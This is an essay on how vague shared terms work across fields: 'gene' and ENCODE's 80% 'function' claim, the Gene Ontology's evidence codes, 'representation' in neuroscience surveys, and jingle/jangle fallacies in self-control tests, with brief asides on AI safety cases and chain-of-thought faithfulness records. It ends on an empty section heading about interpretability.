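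Fujimura calls such a combination of a theory and fixed methods a standardized package. Virologists, geneticists and biochemists could each adopt it without giving up their own problems. A virologist could ask which gene a tumour virus carried, a geneticist could ask which gene had mutated in a family of tumours, and both could use the same tools to look for answers.

"Gene" and "cancer" were already boundary objects, which each field understood in its own way. The package narrowed both, so that a "cancer gene" now had to be a stretch of DNA that a laboratory could isolate and copy. One laboratory could send another a probe, a piece of labelled DNA that sticks to the matching sequence, and the second laboratory could check whether that sequence was present. Grinnell also imposed methods on his collectors, but he did not ask them to accept his ecological theories. Oncogene researchers adopted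 a theory along with the techniques, which made their results easier to combine and probably drew attention away from causes of cancer that the techniques could not detect.

### Can a word be a boundary object?

Star and Griesemer's original definition allows a boundary object to be a concept. They say that boundary objects may be abstract, and their list includes the concept of species. The publisher of *Boundary Objects and Beyond*, which Bowker, Timmermans and colleagues edited in Star's memory, describes boundary objects as "things or theories". Fujimura's examples, "gene" and "cancer", are also concepts.

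At the Berkeley museum, the word "species" was tied to drawers of skins, labels and lists. A curator who doubted a collector's identification could take out the specimen and look. The word connected the groups because they could use it to find the same animals. Without the specimens and records, collectors and biologists could still have talked about species, but they would have lost most of their means of correcting each other.

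A word can be a boundary object if each group uses a stricter definition of it in its own work, the groups need each other's results, and a result obtained with one group's definition can change what another group does. Many shared words meet only the first condition. Each field has its own technical definition and uses a looser one at joint meetings, but the meetings don't change the work that any field does.

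Measured properties are a more awkward case, because a number looks strictly defined wherever it appears. Suppose collectors in two counties had both filled in the box for altitude, one measuring from sea level and the other from the valley floor. Each would have followed a precise procedure, and their forms would have looked compatible. The box would have had a loose common meaning, "how high up", and two strict local ones, but Grinnell would have seen no reason to convert between them. People usually discover in conversation that they mean different things by a word, but mismatched numbers can stay in the same table for years without anyone noticing.

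In AI oversight, the closest thing to one of Grinnell's specimens is the saved record of a model's reasoning, which all three communities already use in their own ways. Like a specimen, the record needs a label, in this case one giving the full prompt and the model version. Without those, nobody can tell whether the prompt contained a misleading hint for the reasoning to mention. "Faithfulness" is more like "species", and it qualifies as a boundary object only if researchers can trace each use of it to records and tests that the other groups can examine.

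### Safety cases

In 2024, researchers writing on the forum LessWrong proposed the safety case as a boundary object for AI safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The researchers took nuclear power as their model. American regulators require engineers to show that a new reactor design has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage. The regulators also publish detailed guidance on how to calculate that chance.

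Under the proposal, each group would use the safety case differently. Applied scientists would build it from tests of a particular AI system. Regulators and lawmakers would treat it as something they can require by law and check. Basic researchers, who study how such systems work in general, would treat the gaps in the argument as research problems, and their answers would make better safety cases possible.

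The safety case fits part of the definition well. The groups would recognise the same document and want different things from it, and applied scientists and regulators would clearly need each other. The fit is weaker for basic researchers, because the proposal offers them the safety case as inspiration for choosing problems. They wouldn't have to make a stricter version of it or give anything back. They would participate fully if, for example, a theoretical result disproved a common assumption and forced applied scientists to rewrite their arguments.

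Star and Griesemer say that the boundary objects at Berkeley were not engineered but emerged as people worked together. The LessWrong group instead wanted to choose the object first and use it to attract collaborators. They acknowledged that this was an unorthodox use of a framework designed for analysis, and that robust safety cases for advanced AI were still hypothetical. Early drafts of such cases would be closer to the sketches used by Lee's exhibition team, since the groups would mainly use them to argue about what a safety case has to contain.

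Regulators may also not want AI safety cases to remain boundary objects for long. A reactor licence is useful because "core damage frequency" means the same thing to the engineer who calculates it and the official who checks it. If the terms in AI safety cases became that exact, the cases would become a standard, or a standardized package with an accepted theory behind it. Until then, a developer could meet a narrow technical definition of "safe" while the public understood the word in its ordinary sense.

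## Genomics: "gene", "function" and the Gene Ontology

The cancer researchers Fujimura studied knew what they meant by a "cancer gene" because they had all learned the same techniques for finding one. Biologists as a whole have never had a single definition of "gene", but the word has been useful to them for more than a century. The word "function" has caused them more trouble, and in 2012 it set off a public dispute about how much of the human genome does anything useful. The databases that store biologists' findings about genes instead have paid staff who keep the vocabulary consistent.

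### What counts as a gene

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, and the human genome has about three billion of them. Cells copy stretches of DNA into RNA and use some of that RNA as a template for making proteins. Molecular biologists usually use "gene" to mean one such stretch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* entry describes this "classical molecular gene" as a sequence that runs from a start signal to a stop signal and specifies a protein, often together with the nearby DNA that controls it.

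Evolutionary biologists and many medical geneticists start from differences between organisms instead. If a difference in DNA goes with a difference in a trait, and offspring inherit the two together in the expected proportions, these researchers say they have found a gene. The gene might be a protein-coding sequence, a switch, or a rearrangement of a whole chromosome. This approach suits evolutionary biologists because natural selection acts only on differences, and medical geneticists because they want to predict who will get a disease.

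Blue eyes show how biologists in different fields can count genes differently. In most blue-eyed people of European descent, the main cause is a change to one base inside a gene called *HERC2*. The change reduces the activity of a neighbouring gene, *OCA2*, whose protein cells need to make pigment. A molecular biologist counts two genes here, while an evolutionary biologist studying how blue eyes spread can count one, with a blue version and a brown version. A medical geneticist mostly encounters *OCA2* as the gene for a form of albinism, which many different mutations in it can cause.

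Molecular biologists don't always agree among themselves about what a gene is either. Cells cut up RNA copies and rejoin the pieces in different ways, so one stretch of DNA can give rise to several proteins, and distant stretches can contribute to the same product. In 2007 a group of genome researchers proposed defining a gene as all the sequences that encode a coherent set of products. When the Human Genome Project reported about 21,000 human genes, roughly a fifth of the number many biologists had expected, it was counting genes in the molecular sense, and nobody can convert that number into a count of heritable differences.

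These differences in meaning are mostly harmless until someone combines two of them in one argument. The philosopher of biology Lenny Moss distinguishes a gene that predicts a trait, which he calls gene-P, from a gene that supplies a template for making molecules, which he calls gene-D. *OCA2* contains the information for making a protein, and a nearby variant predicts blue eyes, but it does not follow that any gene contains the information for making blue eyes. Moss blames this mistake for much of the talk of genes "for" traits. Psychologists would call it a jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name.

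### Asking the biologists

Philosophers and historians had argued for years, mostly from textbooks and old papers, that biologists in different fields think about genes differently. In *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004) tested this claim by turning the philosophers' distinctions into a questionnaire for biologists at the University of Sydney and comparing the answers by field. They also released the questionnaire and the raw data.

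People who identified with different subfields tended to prefer different gene concepts, though Stotz and colleagues report only tentative support, and only for some of their hypotheses. They also found that the classical molecular gene still served as "something like a stereotype" for biologists, even though it often gives no principled way to decide whether a particular sequence is a gene.

This was one questionnaire at one university, and scientists' answers about genes may not match how they use the concept in their research. It is decent evidence that the variation philosophers described is real, but weak evidence about how large it is. The two findings are compatible, because biologists can share a picture of a typical gene and depart from it when their work requires.

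### The case for a vague concept

Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a historian of science who trained as a molecular biologist, thinks the vagueness has been an advantage. In *Gene Concepts* (2000), he argues for an "epistemology of the imprecise" and treats the gene as a boundary object. Researchers at the frontier do not yet know what they are studying. An exact definition would have to be based on their current beliefs, and it might rule out the observations most likely to change those beliefs. They need a concept that is definite enough to set up the next experiment but loose enough to remain usable after the result.

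The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909 for "something" in the reproductive cells that helps to determine a property of the organism, and he deliberately left open what that something was. William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, rejected the theory that genes sit on chromosomes, while Thomas Hunt Morgan's group supported it. They could still argue about the theory because both sides used "gene" for whatever explained the results of breeding experiments.

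Morgan's group bred fruit flies and noticed that offspring inherited some traits together more often than chance would predict, but not always. The more often two traits separated, the further apart the group placed their genes on a chromosome. They mapped genes this way without knowing what genes were made of. For decades afterwards, many biologists thought DNA was too simple to carry heredity. If Johannsen had defined genes as proteins, the later evidence for DNA might have seemed to be about something other than genes.

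The classical concept of the gene remained useful after molecular biologists had their own. The philosopher Marcel Weber studied how researchers found the genes that organise a fly embryo. They began with mutant flies, used breeding experiments to locate the mutation on a chromosome, and then copied and analysed the DNA at that spot. Locating a classical gene led them to a molecular one, although the two concepts do not cover the same things. Rheinberger and Müller-Wille (2021), in *Die offene Zukunft des Gens*, add that new ideas about the gene generally accompanied or followed experimental breakthroughs, so biologists did not get their best results by settling the definition first.

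It is less clear that vagueness itself caused the success. Morgan's group was vague about what a gene was but had exact methods for identifying one and measuring its distance from the next. In *Hans-Jörg Rheinberger and Staffan Müller-Wille, The Gene*, a review of the two historians' book, Aylward (2018) finds their case for fuzziness convincing but wonders whether they have written the history of a single concept. It might be a "motley group of distinct concepts" with a common name and ancestry. In that case, the success came from several fairly precise concepts and the people who found ways to move between them.

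In *The epistemic goal of a concept* (2010), the philosopher of biology Ingo Brigandt counts such a change of meaning as rational if it helps researchers achieve what they use the concept for. Classical geneticists wanted to predict patterns of inheritance, while molecular biologists want to explain how DNA contributes to making RNA and proteins, so neither group had to give up its own meaning of "gene". This also suggests that vagueness becomes a problem when people with different goals have to draw a conclusion from the same statement.

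### Does 80% of the genome have a function?

The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) is a large consortium that set out to find every functional element in the human genome. In September 2012 it announced that its data had allowed it to "assign biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". Less than 2% of the genome codes for protein, and many biologists regarded most of the rest as "junk DNA" that does nothing for the organism. Newspapers reported that ENCODE had proved these biologists wrong, and *Science* headlined its news story "ENCODE Project Writes Eulogy for Junk DNA".

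ENCODE had searched 147 types of cell for DNA that cells copied into RNA, DNA with proteins bound to it, and chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around. Its main paper defined a functional element as a stretch of DNA that encodes a defined product or displays a reproducible biochemical signature. A base counted towards the 80% if it took part in at least one such biochemical event in at least one type of cell. DNA copied into RNA alone made up 62% of the genome, whereas the sites where ENCODE had detected regulatory proteins made up about 8%. Under this rule, adding another test or type of cell can raise the total but not lower it.

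Biologists often use "function" in one of two senses, both stricter than ENCODE's. In the selected-effect sense, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that caused natural selection to preserve it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. In the causal-role sense, a part has a function if it contributes to something a researcher wants to explain. The thumping could then have a function in an account of how doctors diagnose heart disease. ENCODE's criterion required only a biochemical event, whether or not it contributed to anything a researcher wanted to explain.

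Selected effects leave traces in DNA. Carriers of harmful mutations leave fewer descendants, so sequences where mutations do harm change more slowly than sequences where they make no difference. Biologists call this purifying selection and estimate its extent by comparing genomes. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts conservative estimates at 3 to 8% of bases. Better instruments could not close the gap between 8% and ENCODE's 80%, because the two figures measure different things.

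### The critics and the reply

In *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013), Dan Graur and colleagues attacked ENCODE's claim that 80% of the genome is functional. They argued that, because selection maintains less than 10% of the genome, the claim implies that at least 70% performs functions that no mutation can ever damage. They compared this to leaving a television on, unattended, and expecting it to still work after a million years. They also accused ENCODE of a logical error. *On causal roles and selected effects*, a later paper on the same side, explains that important genes produce RNA, but not every stretch of DNA that produces RNA is important, because some copying and binding happens by accident.

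The television argument is decisive if "functional" means that selection maintains the sequence. It doesn't refute the claim that the activity occurs, since DNA that does nothing for the organism can keep binding proteins by accident however much it mutates. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* repeats a comparison that makes the same distinction. A pedestrian hit by a car dents the hood, but nobody would call that the pedestrian's function.

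W. Ford Doolittle's *Is Junk DNA Bunk?*, also from 2013, imagines running ENCODE's tests on pufferfish, which have much less DNA than humans, and on some lungfish, which have many times more. If the number of functional elements stayed about the same, most of the lungfish's extra DNA would be junk or, at most, have some structural role. If the number rose with genome size, then either lungfish are far more complicated than people, or they spread the same functions over more DNA, or the tests pick up many things that biologists would not normally call functions. Doolittle thought there was good reason to accept the last two explanations.

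A year later, *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology* (Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues, 2014) suggested that biologists say every structure in the genome has effects but only some have functions. This would remove the ambiguity, but it would also reserve the more impressive word for one side's interests. Medical researchers have some reason to object. *On causal roles and selected effects* gives the example of the repeated DNA sequences involved in Huntington's disease. These sequences are not there to cause the disease, but neurologists still need to know that they do.

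ENCODE replied in 2014 with *Defining Functional DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, by Manolis Kellis and colleagues. They described three ways to look for function: seeing what happens when a sequence changes, looking for signs of selection, and measuring biochemical activity. All three can miss functional sequences. Deleting a gene from a mouse often has no visible effect, for example, and comparisons between species can overlook sequences that became useful only recently. Kellis and colleagues recommended combining the methods, and said that their maps of biochemical activity mattered far more than any interim estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

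That was a sensible position and a considerable retreat from the 2012 publicity. The consortium had foreseen the difficulty. When the results came out, Ewan Birney, who coordinated the analysis, wrote on his blog that no single definition of "functional" worked for all conversations. He had originally wanted to give a conservative figure of 20% alongside the 80%, but two percentages seemed too much to explain. The group chose 80% partly because it included all of ENCODE's experiments and partly because it better conveyed a genome "alive with activity".

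The paper defined the term, and the lead analyst knew the definition was contentious, but the public still drew a conclusion that depended on a different definition. One way to catch this is to replace the word with its definition. "80% of the genome takes part in a detectable biochemical event in at least one type of cell" is an interesting result, but it would not have persuaded anyone to abandon the idea of junk DNA.

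Separating the two senses has not ended the research dispute, because biologists still have to find out which activities matter. The more recent *Genomic indicators of gene function* assumes by default that DNA of unknown function is junk, and combines evolutionary and biochemical evidence to look for exceptions. By then, researchers on both sides could at least state what evidence would settle whether a particular stretch of DNA was junk.

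### How the Gene Ontology manages its terms

Databases need a precise vocabulary because a search for one word won't find entries that use a synonym. In the late 1990s, a biologist who wanted every gene involved in making proteins might have had to search one database for "protein synthesis" and another for "translation". The same word could also have different meanings, as with "bud", which refers to a daughter cell in yeast research and the beginning of a tooth in research on mouse embryos.

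In 1998 the people who ran the databases for fruit flies, yeast and mice set up the Gene Ontology to deal with this. In computing, an ontology is a set of defined terms with stated relations between them. Every term in the Gene Ontology has an identifying number, a written definition, and links to broader and narrower terms. Familiar alternatives remain as synonyms, so biologists can keep using them in their own laboratories.

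The founders described each gene's product in three separate ways rather than under a single heading of "function": what it does at the molecular level, which larger process it contributes to, and where in the cell it acts. Cytochrome c, for example, carries electrons, helps release energy from food, and works in the mitochondria. The project's guidelines also exclude disease, on the grounds that causing cancer is not the normal function of any gene. This rule roughly matches the selected-effect critics' view of Huntington's disease. A doctor who wants to know which genes cause cancer has to look in another database.

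Curators, who are mostly trained biologists, connect the terms to genes. A curator reads a paper, identifies the gene and species studied, and picks the most specific term that the results support. The software automatically applies all the broader terms above it, so one wrong choice can add several wrong annotations. The curator also records the paper and an evidence code for the kind of support behind the annotation. This table lists some of the most common codes.

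| Code | What the annotation rests on |
|---|---|
| IDA (direct assay) | An experiment measured the activity itself, such as a purified protein cutting DNA |
| IMP (mutant phenotype) | Something changed when researchers altered the gene |
| ISS (sequence or structural similarity) | The gene resembles one that researchers have already tested |
| IC (inferred by curator) | A curator reasoned from other annotations |
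| IEA (electronic annotation) | A program assigned the term, and no curator checked that case |
| ND (no data) | A curator looked for evidence and found none |

The last code is useful because an empty field would not show whether anyone had looked. The codes also help users avoid circular reasoning. A researcher testing whether genes with similar sequences do similar things has to leave out the many annotations that exist only because somebody assumed this.

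Readers can use an annotation's evidence code to decide what kinds of error to suspect, and its reference to find the source and check. The codes don't rank annotations by quality, and the project warns users against reading them that way. A careless direct assay can be less reliable than a careful computer prediction.

### Who maintains the vocabulary

In *Data-Centric Biology* (2016), the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli argues that data can move between laboratories only because curators detach them from the setting that produced them, then describe that setting well enough for strangers to judge whether the data suit a new purpose. Curators need to understand laboratory work as well as computing. They get little recognition, since scientific careers depend mainly on publishing discoveries. Users seldom tell curators about mistakes.

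Curators also have more authority than their title suggests. When they define a term and decide where it belongs, they commit the database to a view of how organisms work, and that view determines how search results are sorted. Leonelli regards such classifications as a kind of theory. The project consults specialists about contested terms, but somebody still has to decide whom to invite and when to end the discussion.

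The vocabulary also has to keep changing. *How the Gene Ontology Evolves* (2011), which Leonelli wrote with four people who worked on the ontology, identifies five reasons for revising it: curators find inconsistencies, the project expands into new areas, groups of users turn out to mean different things by a term, a discovery changes what a term means, or curators need new kinds of relation between terms. The paper is an account from inside the project, and it covers how revisions happen better than who was unhappy with them.

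A system this strict would not have suited Johannsen in 1909, when nobody could have written the definitions. But the Gene Ontology does not define "gene", and it mostly records results that researchers have already published in whatever words they chose. Biologists can therefore stay vague while they explore, provided someone later sorts out what they found. That work costs money, and only well-studied organisms have many curators of their own. For most other species, programs supply nearly all the annotations, largely by copying what curators wrote about a few well-studied ones such as yeast, flies and mice.

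## Cognitive science: "representation" and one name for several things

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, linguists, neuroscientists, philosophers and anthropologists. From the start it has relied on words they could all use, such as "information", "computation" and above all "representation". Unlike the terms in the Gene Ontology, these words have no curators. Researchers have disagreed, sometimes sharply, about whether the disciplines ever became one science.

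### Computer programs as goods for trade

Cognitive science began in the 1950s, when American psychologists were giving up behaviourism, which had confined them to studying stimuli and responses. The new idea was that thinking is a kind of computation. A computer stores symbols that stand for things and transforms them by rules, and perhaps a mind does too. By the late 1970s the field had its own journal and society. Of the four founders Gentner (2010) lists, two worked in artificial intelligence and two were psychologists who leaned towards it, because psychologists who joined the field felt they had a lot to learn from AI.

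The philosopher Paul Thagard applied Galison's idea of a trading zone to cognitive science at a 1998 symposium, whose abstracts appeared as Schunn and Epstein's *Interdisciplinarity of Cognitive Science*. He described one zone where psychologists and AI researchers exchanged computer models of thinking, and another where psychologists and philosophers exchanged accounts of how people reason and how they ought to.

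Research on analogy, one of Thagard's examples, shows what the exchange could produce. In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand an analogy by matching relations and mostly ignoring surface features. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons go round the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow and hot. Gentner and two computer scientists turned this proposal into a program. It takes two descriptions written as relations, pairs the relations that match, ranks connected systems of matches above isolated ones, and fills gaps in one description from the other. Thagard and the psychologist Keith Holyoak wrote a rival program that also took account of similar meanings and the purpose of the analogy. Experimenters could compare both programs' choices with people's.

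This is a real exchange by the standards Galison's cases suggest. The program is specific, other people can run it, and its predictions about human subjects can turn out wrong. But somebody has to write the two descriptions first, and in 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that the programmer had done the hard part by deciding how to represent the atom and the solar system.

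Thagard has since told Marshall, in *Brains to Social Sciences*, that cognitive science is also "a manufacturing zone" for hypotheses that no single field could have produced. His example is Chris Eliasmith's Semantic Pointer Architecture, which combines ideas from neuroscience, computing, philosophy, psychology and linguistics. Thagard thinks it is the best theory of mind available. He is not a neutral judge of the field, but readers can accept his account of the theory's origins without sharing his opinion of it.

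### Did the disciplines integrate?

In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) asked whether cognitive science had changed from a multidisciplinary field, in which several disciplines study the same subject side by side, into an interdisciplinary one with a common core. They looked at where authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* worked, which journals it was connected to by citations, what subjects cognitive science faculty had doctorates in, and what undergraduates had to study. They found that psychology had largely absorbed the journal, that universities did not agree on what a cognitive science degree should contain, and that anthropology, one of the founding disciplines, had almost disappeared.

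Psychologists had long been prominent. At the 1998 symposium, Christian Schunn reported that psychology and computer science dominated the society's journal and its annual meeting. But he also found that a growing share of recent work, about 30 to 50%, combined disciplines. Computer science seems to have lost much of its share since then, although the two studies used somewhat different measures.

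The society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, published a set of replies. The most detailed is *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, by the anthropologically minded psychologist Andrea Bender (2019). She accepts most of the data but thinks citation counts miss a lot of anthropology, because anthropologists often publish in books or in other fields' journals. For example, one *Cognitive Science* article that she considers a model of interdisciplinary work cites 51 sources. More than half are anthropological, but only two of those appeared in anthropology journals. Bender also searched *Topics* and found that 55 of 442 contributions, or 12%, dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods.

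The point about citations is good, but the 12% is less persuasive because the editors of *Topics* deliberately recruit work from outside the mainstream. The 12% figure shows that anthropologists will contribute when invited, but not that they are routinely part of the field.

Other replies question whether integration was the right goal. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, rejects the idea that the field needs a single cohesive theory. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, thinks the questions of what minds are, where they come from and how they work already give the field a coherent subject. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in their *Response to Núñez et al.*, say the criteria don't reflect the nature of the field, which they regard as thriving.

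Thagard and his opponents may be measuring different stages of the same process. One would expect a creole, the last of Galison's stages, to have shared degrees and a common core. The records are fairly strong evidence that cognitive science as a whole did not reach that stage, but much weaker evidence against productive exchange on particular problems, such as analogy, where researchers in two or three disciplines needed each other's results.

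### Four things "representation" can mean

The fusiform face area, a region near the base of the brain, responds strongly when people look at faces. Neuroscientists often say it represents faces. They could mean at least four things by this.

| Sense of "represents" | What it requires of the face area | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates with a stimulus | It becomes more active when the person sees a face | Record its activity while showing pictures |
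| Carries information | An observer can tell from its activity whether the picture was a face | Train a program to guess the picture from the recording |
| Is used by the system | Other parts of the brain rely on it for information about faces | Disturb the area and see whether face recognition suffers |
| Can misrepresent | Its response is an error when the picture shows a house | Establish what the response is supposed to indicate |

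Philosophers usually insist on the last sense, in which a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it, whereas a map can put a river in the wrong place. On this view, if nothing the face area does could count as a mistake, it carries information about faces without representing them.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, divide up the territory differently, and their version shows how far apart the senses can be. Suppose a volunteer looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Let *s* be the apple's ripeness and *r* the response of some group of neurons. The entropy *H* of a quantity measures how uncertain it is, and the mutual information *I*(*s*;*r*) measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Pohl and colleagues define

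- sensitivity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes
- specificity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*r*), the share of the variation in the response that ripeness accounts for

If half the apples are ripe, *H*(*s*) is 1 bit. If the neurons have four equally common levels of response, *H*(*r*) is 2 bits. If the two higher levels occur only with ripe apples and the two lower levels only with unripe ones, the response fully determines ripeness, so *I*(*s*;*r*) is 1 bit and sensitivity is 1. Specificity is only 0.5, because half of the variation in the response is unrelated to ripeness and might reflect something else, such as the colour of the packaging.

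Pohl and colleagues add two further dimensions. A response is invariant if it stays the same across equally ripe apples that differ in other features, such as colour. It is functional if the brain uses it, for instance to decide whether to eat the apple. An experimenter who tests only red ripe apples and green unripe ones may mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness. Adding apples that stay green when ripe would expose the mistake.

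Carrying information about something is a weak requirement for representing it. A signal can lose information about the outside world as it passes from one stage of processing to the next, but it can't gain any. The eye therefore carries at least as much information about faces as any later visual area that depends on it, yet few people would say it represents them. Evidence that the brain uses the information has to come from intervention. When researchers stimulated neurons that responded most strongly to a particular direction of motion in monkeys' brains, the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

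Working researchers mix these ideas. For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) emailed 266 authors and got 102 answers. Half of those he emailed recorded "place cells", neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and the rest used statistical programs to read human brain scans. Nearly all who answered agreed that a representation links neural activity to something in the environment, but they variously said that the activity points to that thing, carries information about it, encodes it or maps it. Place-cell researchers usually used "information" to mean a statistical measure like the one above, while those who read brain scans usually meant the content, such as a rabbit or a banana.

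### What researchers say when asked

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tried to find out how researchers apply the word "representation" without asking them to define it. Their assistants sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and they also advertised the survey online. After exclusions from the 736 completed surveys, Favela and Machery analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

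Each participant read four descriptions of invented experiments in which part of the brain responded to faces. They then rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), that the brain's activity represented the stimuli, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them. For three of the experiments, different participants read different versions.

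| What varied | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|
| One neuron responded, or a whole brain area | Very little |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; the effect for neuroscientists was too small to count |
| The area merely correlated with faces, or belonged to a network that used its response | No detectable effect |

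In the fourth experiment, the area responded once to a house, and participants rated whether this was an error. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would be willing to call it a misrepresentation, but neuroscientists and psychologists were mostly unwilling to do so.

An overwhelming majority in every discipline said that cognition involves representations. Yet when asked whether particular brain activity was a representation, on average they neither agreed nor disagreed. They were much more willing to say that the activity responded to the stimulus or carried information about it. Answers clustered in the middle, so the neutral average was not the result of a split between people who agreed and people who disagreed.

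The scientists may have answered neutrally because they were cautious and wanted more evidence than a short description can provide. A reader suggested this to Favela and Machery about the misrepresentation result, and one of them replied that the data could not exclude it. It explains the other neutral answers less convincingly, because participants who were waiting for evidence that the brain used the response should have changed their answers when told about the network.

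Surprisingly, the disciplines hardly differed in the survey. Unlike "gene", whose meaning tends to vary by field, "representation" seems about equally unclear across disciplines. However, the survey could not compare smaller specialties, and researchers may well use the term more strictly in the laboratory than on a questionnaire. Vilarroya's two groups used different measures of information even though they described representation in similar terms.

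Inman Harvey, a critic of representational theories, pointed out another way for researchers to agree by accident. Some use representations to explain behaviour, while others regard them as what a theory has to explain, but both will say that cognition involves representations.

### Reform it, drop it or leave it alone

Pohl and colleagues want to reform the vocabulary by having researchers say which dimension an experiment tested, so that readers can see whether two papers about "representing" faces tested the same thing. Opponents of representational theories would rather drop the word "representation" and describe how neural activity responds to the world and changes over time. Favela and Machery note that neuroscientists already have the mathematical tools for this and are comfortable with causal and informational descriptions.

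A year later, in a *Precis* of their paper, Favela and Machery (2024) thought neither plan was likely to succeed, because scientists had shown little interest in philosophers' definitions and the word was already in wide use. As a third option, they proposed accepting the imprecision, as Rheinberger does for "gene", partly because a more exact concept might not work across so many disciplines. The neuroscientist John Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, called this "a sad fate for a concept as deep and important as representation".

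Others see little to fix. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa regard ambiguity as a sign of science in progress. In a commentary that shares the survey's title, Richmond (2023) argues that concepts do more than sort things into categories. Engineers model traffic as a fluid because the equations are useful, and asking them in a survey whether traffic *is* a fluid would miss why they use the model. "Representation" might be useful in the same way.

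The comparison is limited because neuroscientists report finding where the brain represents something, whereas traffic engineers do not claim to have found a liquid on the motorway. Neuroscientists who report such a finding are using the word to classify a brain area, so readers need to know what criterion the area met.

Vilarroya thinks the lack of a definition has not held back research, but that researchers' unstated assumptions about representation affect which experiments they run and how they interpret them. This seems right. Two laboratories can each do good work with a vague word, but the vagueness matters when they argue about a conclusion. For example, brain scans show that areas which control movement can become active when people use concepts. Some researchers take this activity to be part of the concept, while critics call it incidental. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can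 settle the dispute without a more precise account of representation. Still, disturbing those areas and testing comprehension would be a good start on finding out whether people use that activity to understand a word.

### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists who build tests have known about this kind of problem for more than a century. In 1904 Edward Thorndike warned against the "jingle" fallacy of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and credited the term to a Professor Aikins. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the reverse, the "jangle" fallacy of assuming that two things are different because their names differ. Kelley was thinking of intelligence tests and school achievement tests, which he believed measured largely the same thing.

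The effort to clean up "representation" offers an example of each. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the proportion of sick people it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the proportion of healthy people it correctly clears. Pohl and colleagues use the same two terms for quantities that are mathematically quite different, and they have to warn readers about this because anyone who compared the two sets of figures would commit the jingle fallacy. Earlier researchers had also studied what Pohl and colleagues call specificity under the name "coding efficiency", so someone who searched for only one of these names could miss the evidence published under the other.

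Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. A typing test is easy to check because one can watch the person type. Nobody can observe self-control or anxiety directly, so in 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test by a network of predictions. If a questionnaire measures self-control, people with high scores should, for instance, save more money and miss fewer deadlines. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory behind it is wrong, and finding out which may take several more studies.

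Four years later, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two checks that correspond to the two fallacies. Tests with the same name should agree, even if they use different methods, and tests with different names should not agree too closely.

Tests of self-control do badly on the first check. Some are questionnaires, with items such as "I am good at resisting temptation". Others are timed tasks. In the Stroop task, people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the ink colour, and the tester measures how much the conflicting word slows them down. In 2011, Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern combined results from more than 33,000 people. Self-report questionnaires had an average correlation of about 0.50 with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Stroop-type tasks averaged only about 0.15 with each other and 0.10 with the questionnaires.

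A correlation of 0.10 is very low. If scores on both tests follow the usual bell curve, the tests will rank two randomly chosen people in opposite orders about 47% of the time, compared with 50% for two unrelated tests. Even at a correlation of 0.50, this would happen with one pair in three.

With a small group, the disagreement can be total. These numbers are made up.

| Student | Questionnaire (out of 50, higher is better) | Rank | Stroop delay (milliseconds, lower is better) | Rank |
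|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 44 | 1 | 140 | 5 |
| Ben | 39 | 2 | 115 | 4 |
| Chloe | 33 | 3 | 90 | 3 |
| Dev | 27 | 4 | 70 | 2 |
| Eve | 21 | 5 | 45 | 1 |

Ana has the most self-control by one test and the least by the other. If her grades are the best in the group and Eve's are the worst, with the others in between, a researcher who uses the questionnaire will report that self-control goes with good grades, while one who uses the Stroop task will report the opposite. Neither has made an error in measurement or arithmetic. Averaging the two ranks doesn't help, because every student's average rank is third.

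Low agreement between real tests may also be due to unreliable scores. Many laboratory tasks give unstable scores for individuals, partly because experimenters designed them to have a similar effect on everyone, and a test with very unstable scores cannot correlate strongly with other tests. Duckworth and Kern concluded that self-control was still a coherent construct, best measured by several methods together. That advice is good only if the tests are noisy measures of one thing rather than measures of different things.

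Giving each test twice can show whether the two tests disagree because of noise. If Ana again comes first on the questionnaire and last on the Stroop task a month later, and the others also keep their places, noise is not the explanation and the two tests need different names. The same check would be useful for tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness, which also disagree with each other.

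## "Mechanistic": a term that divided interpretability researchers

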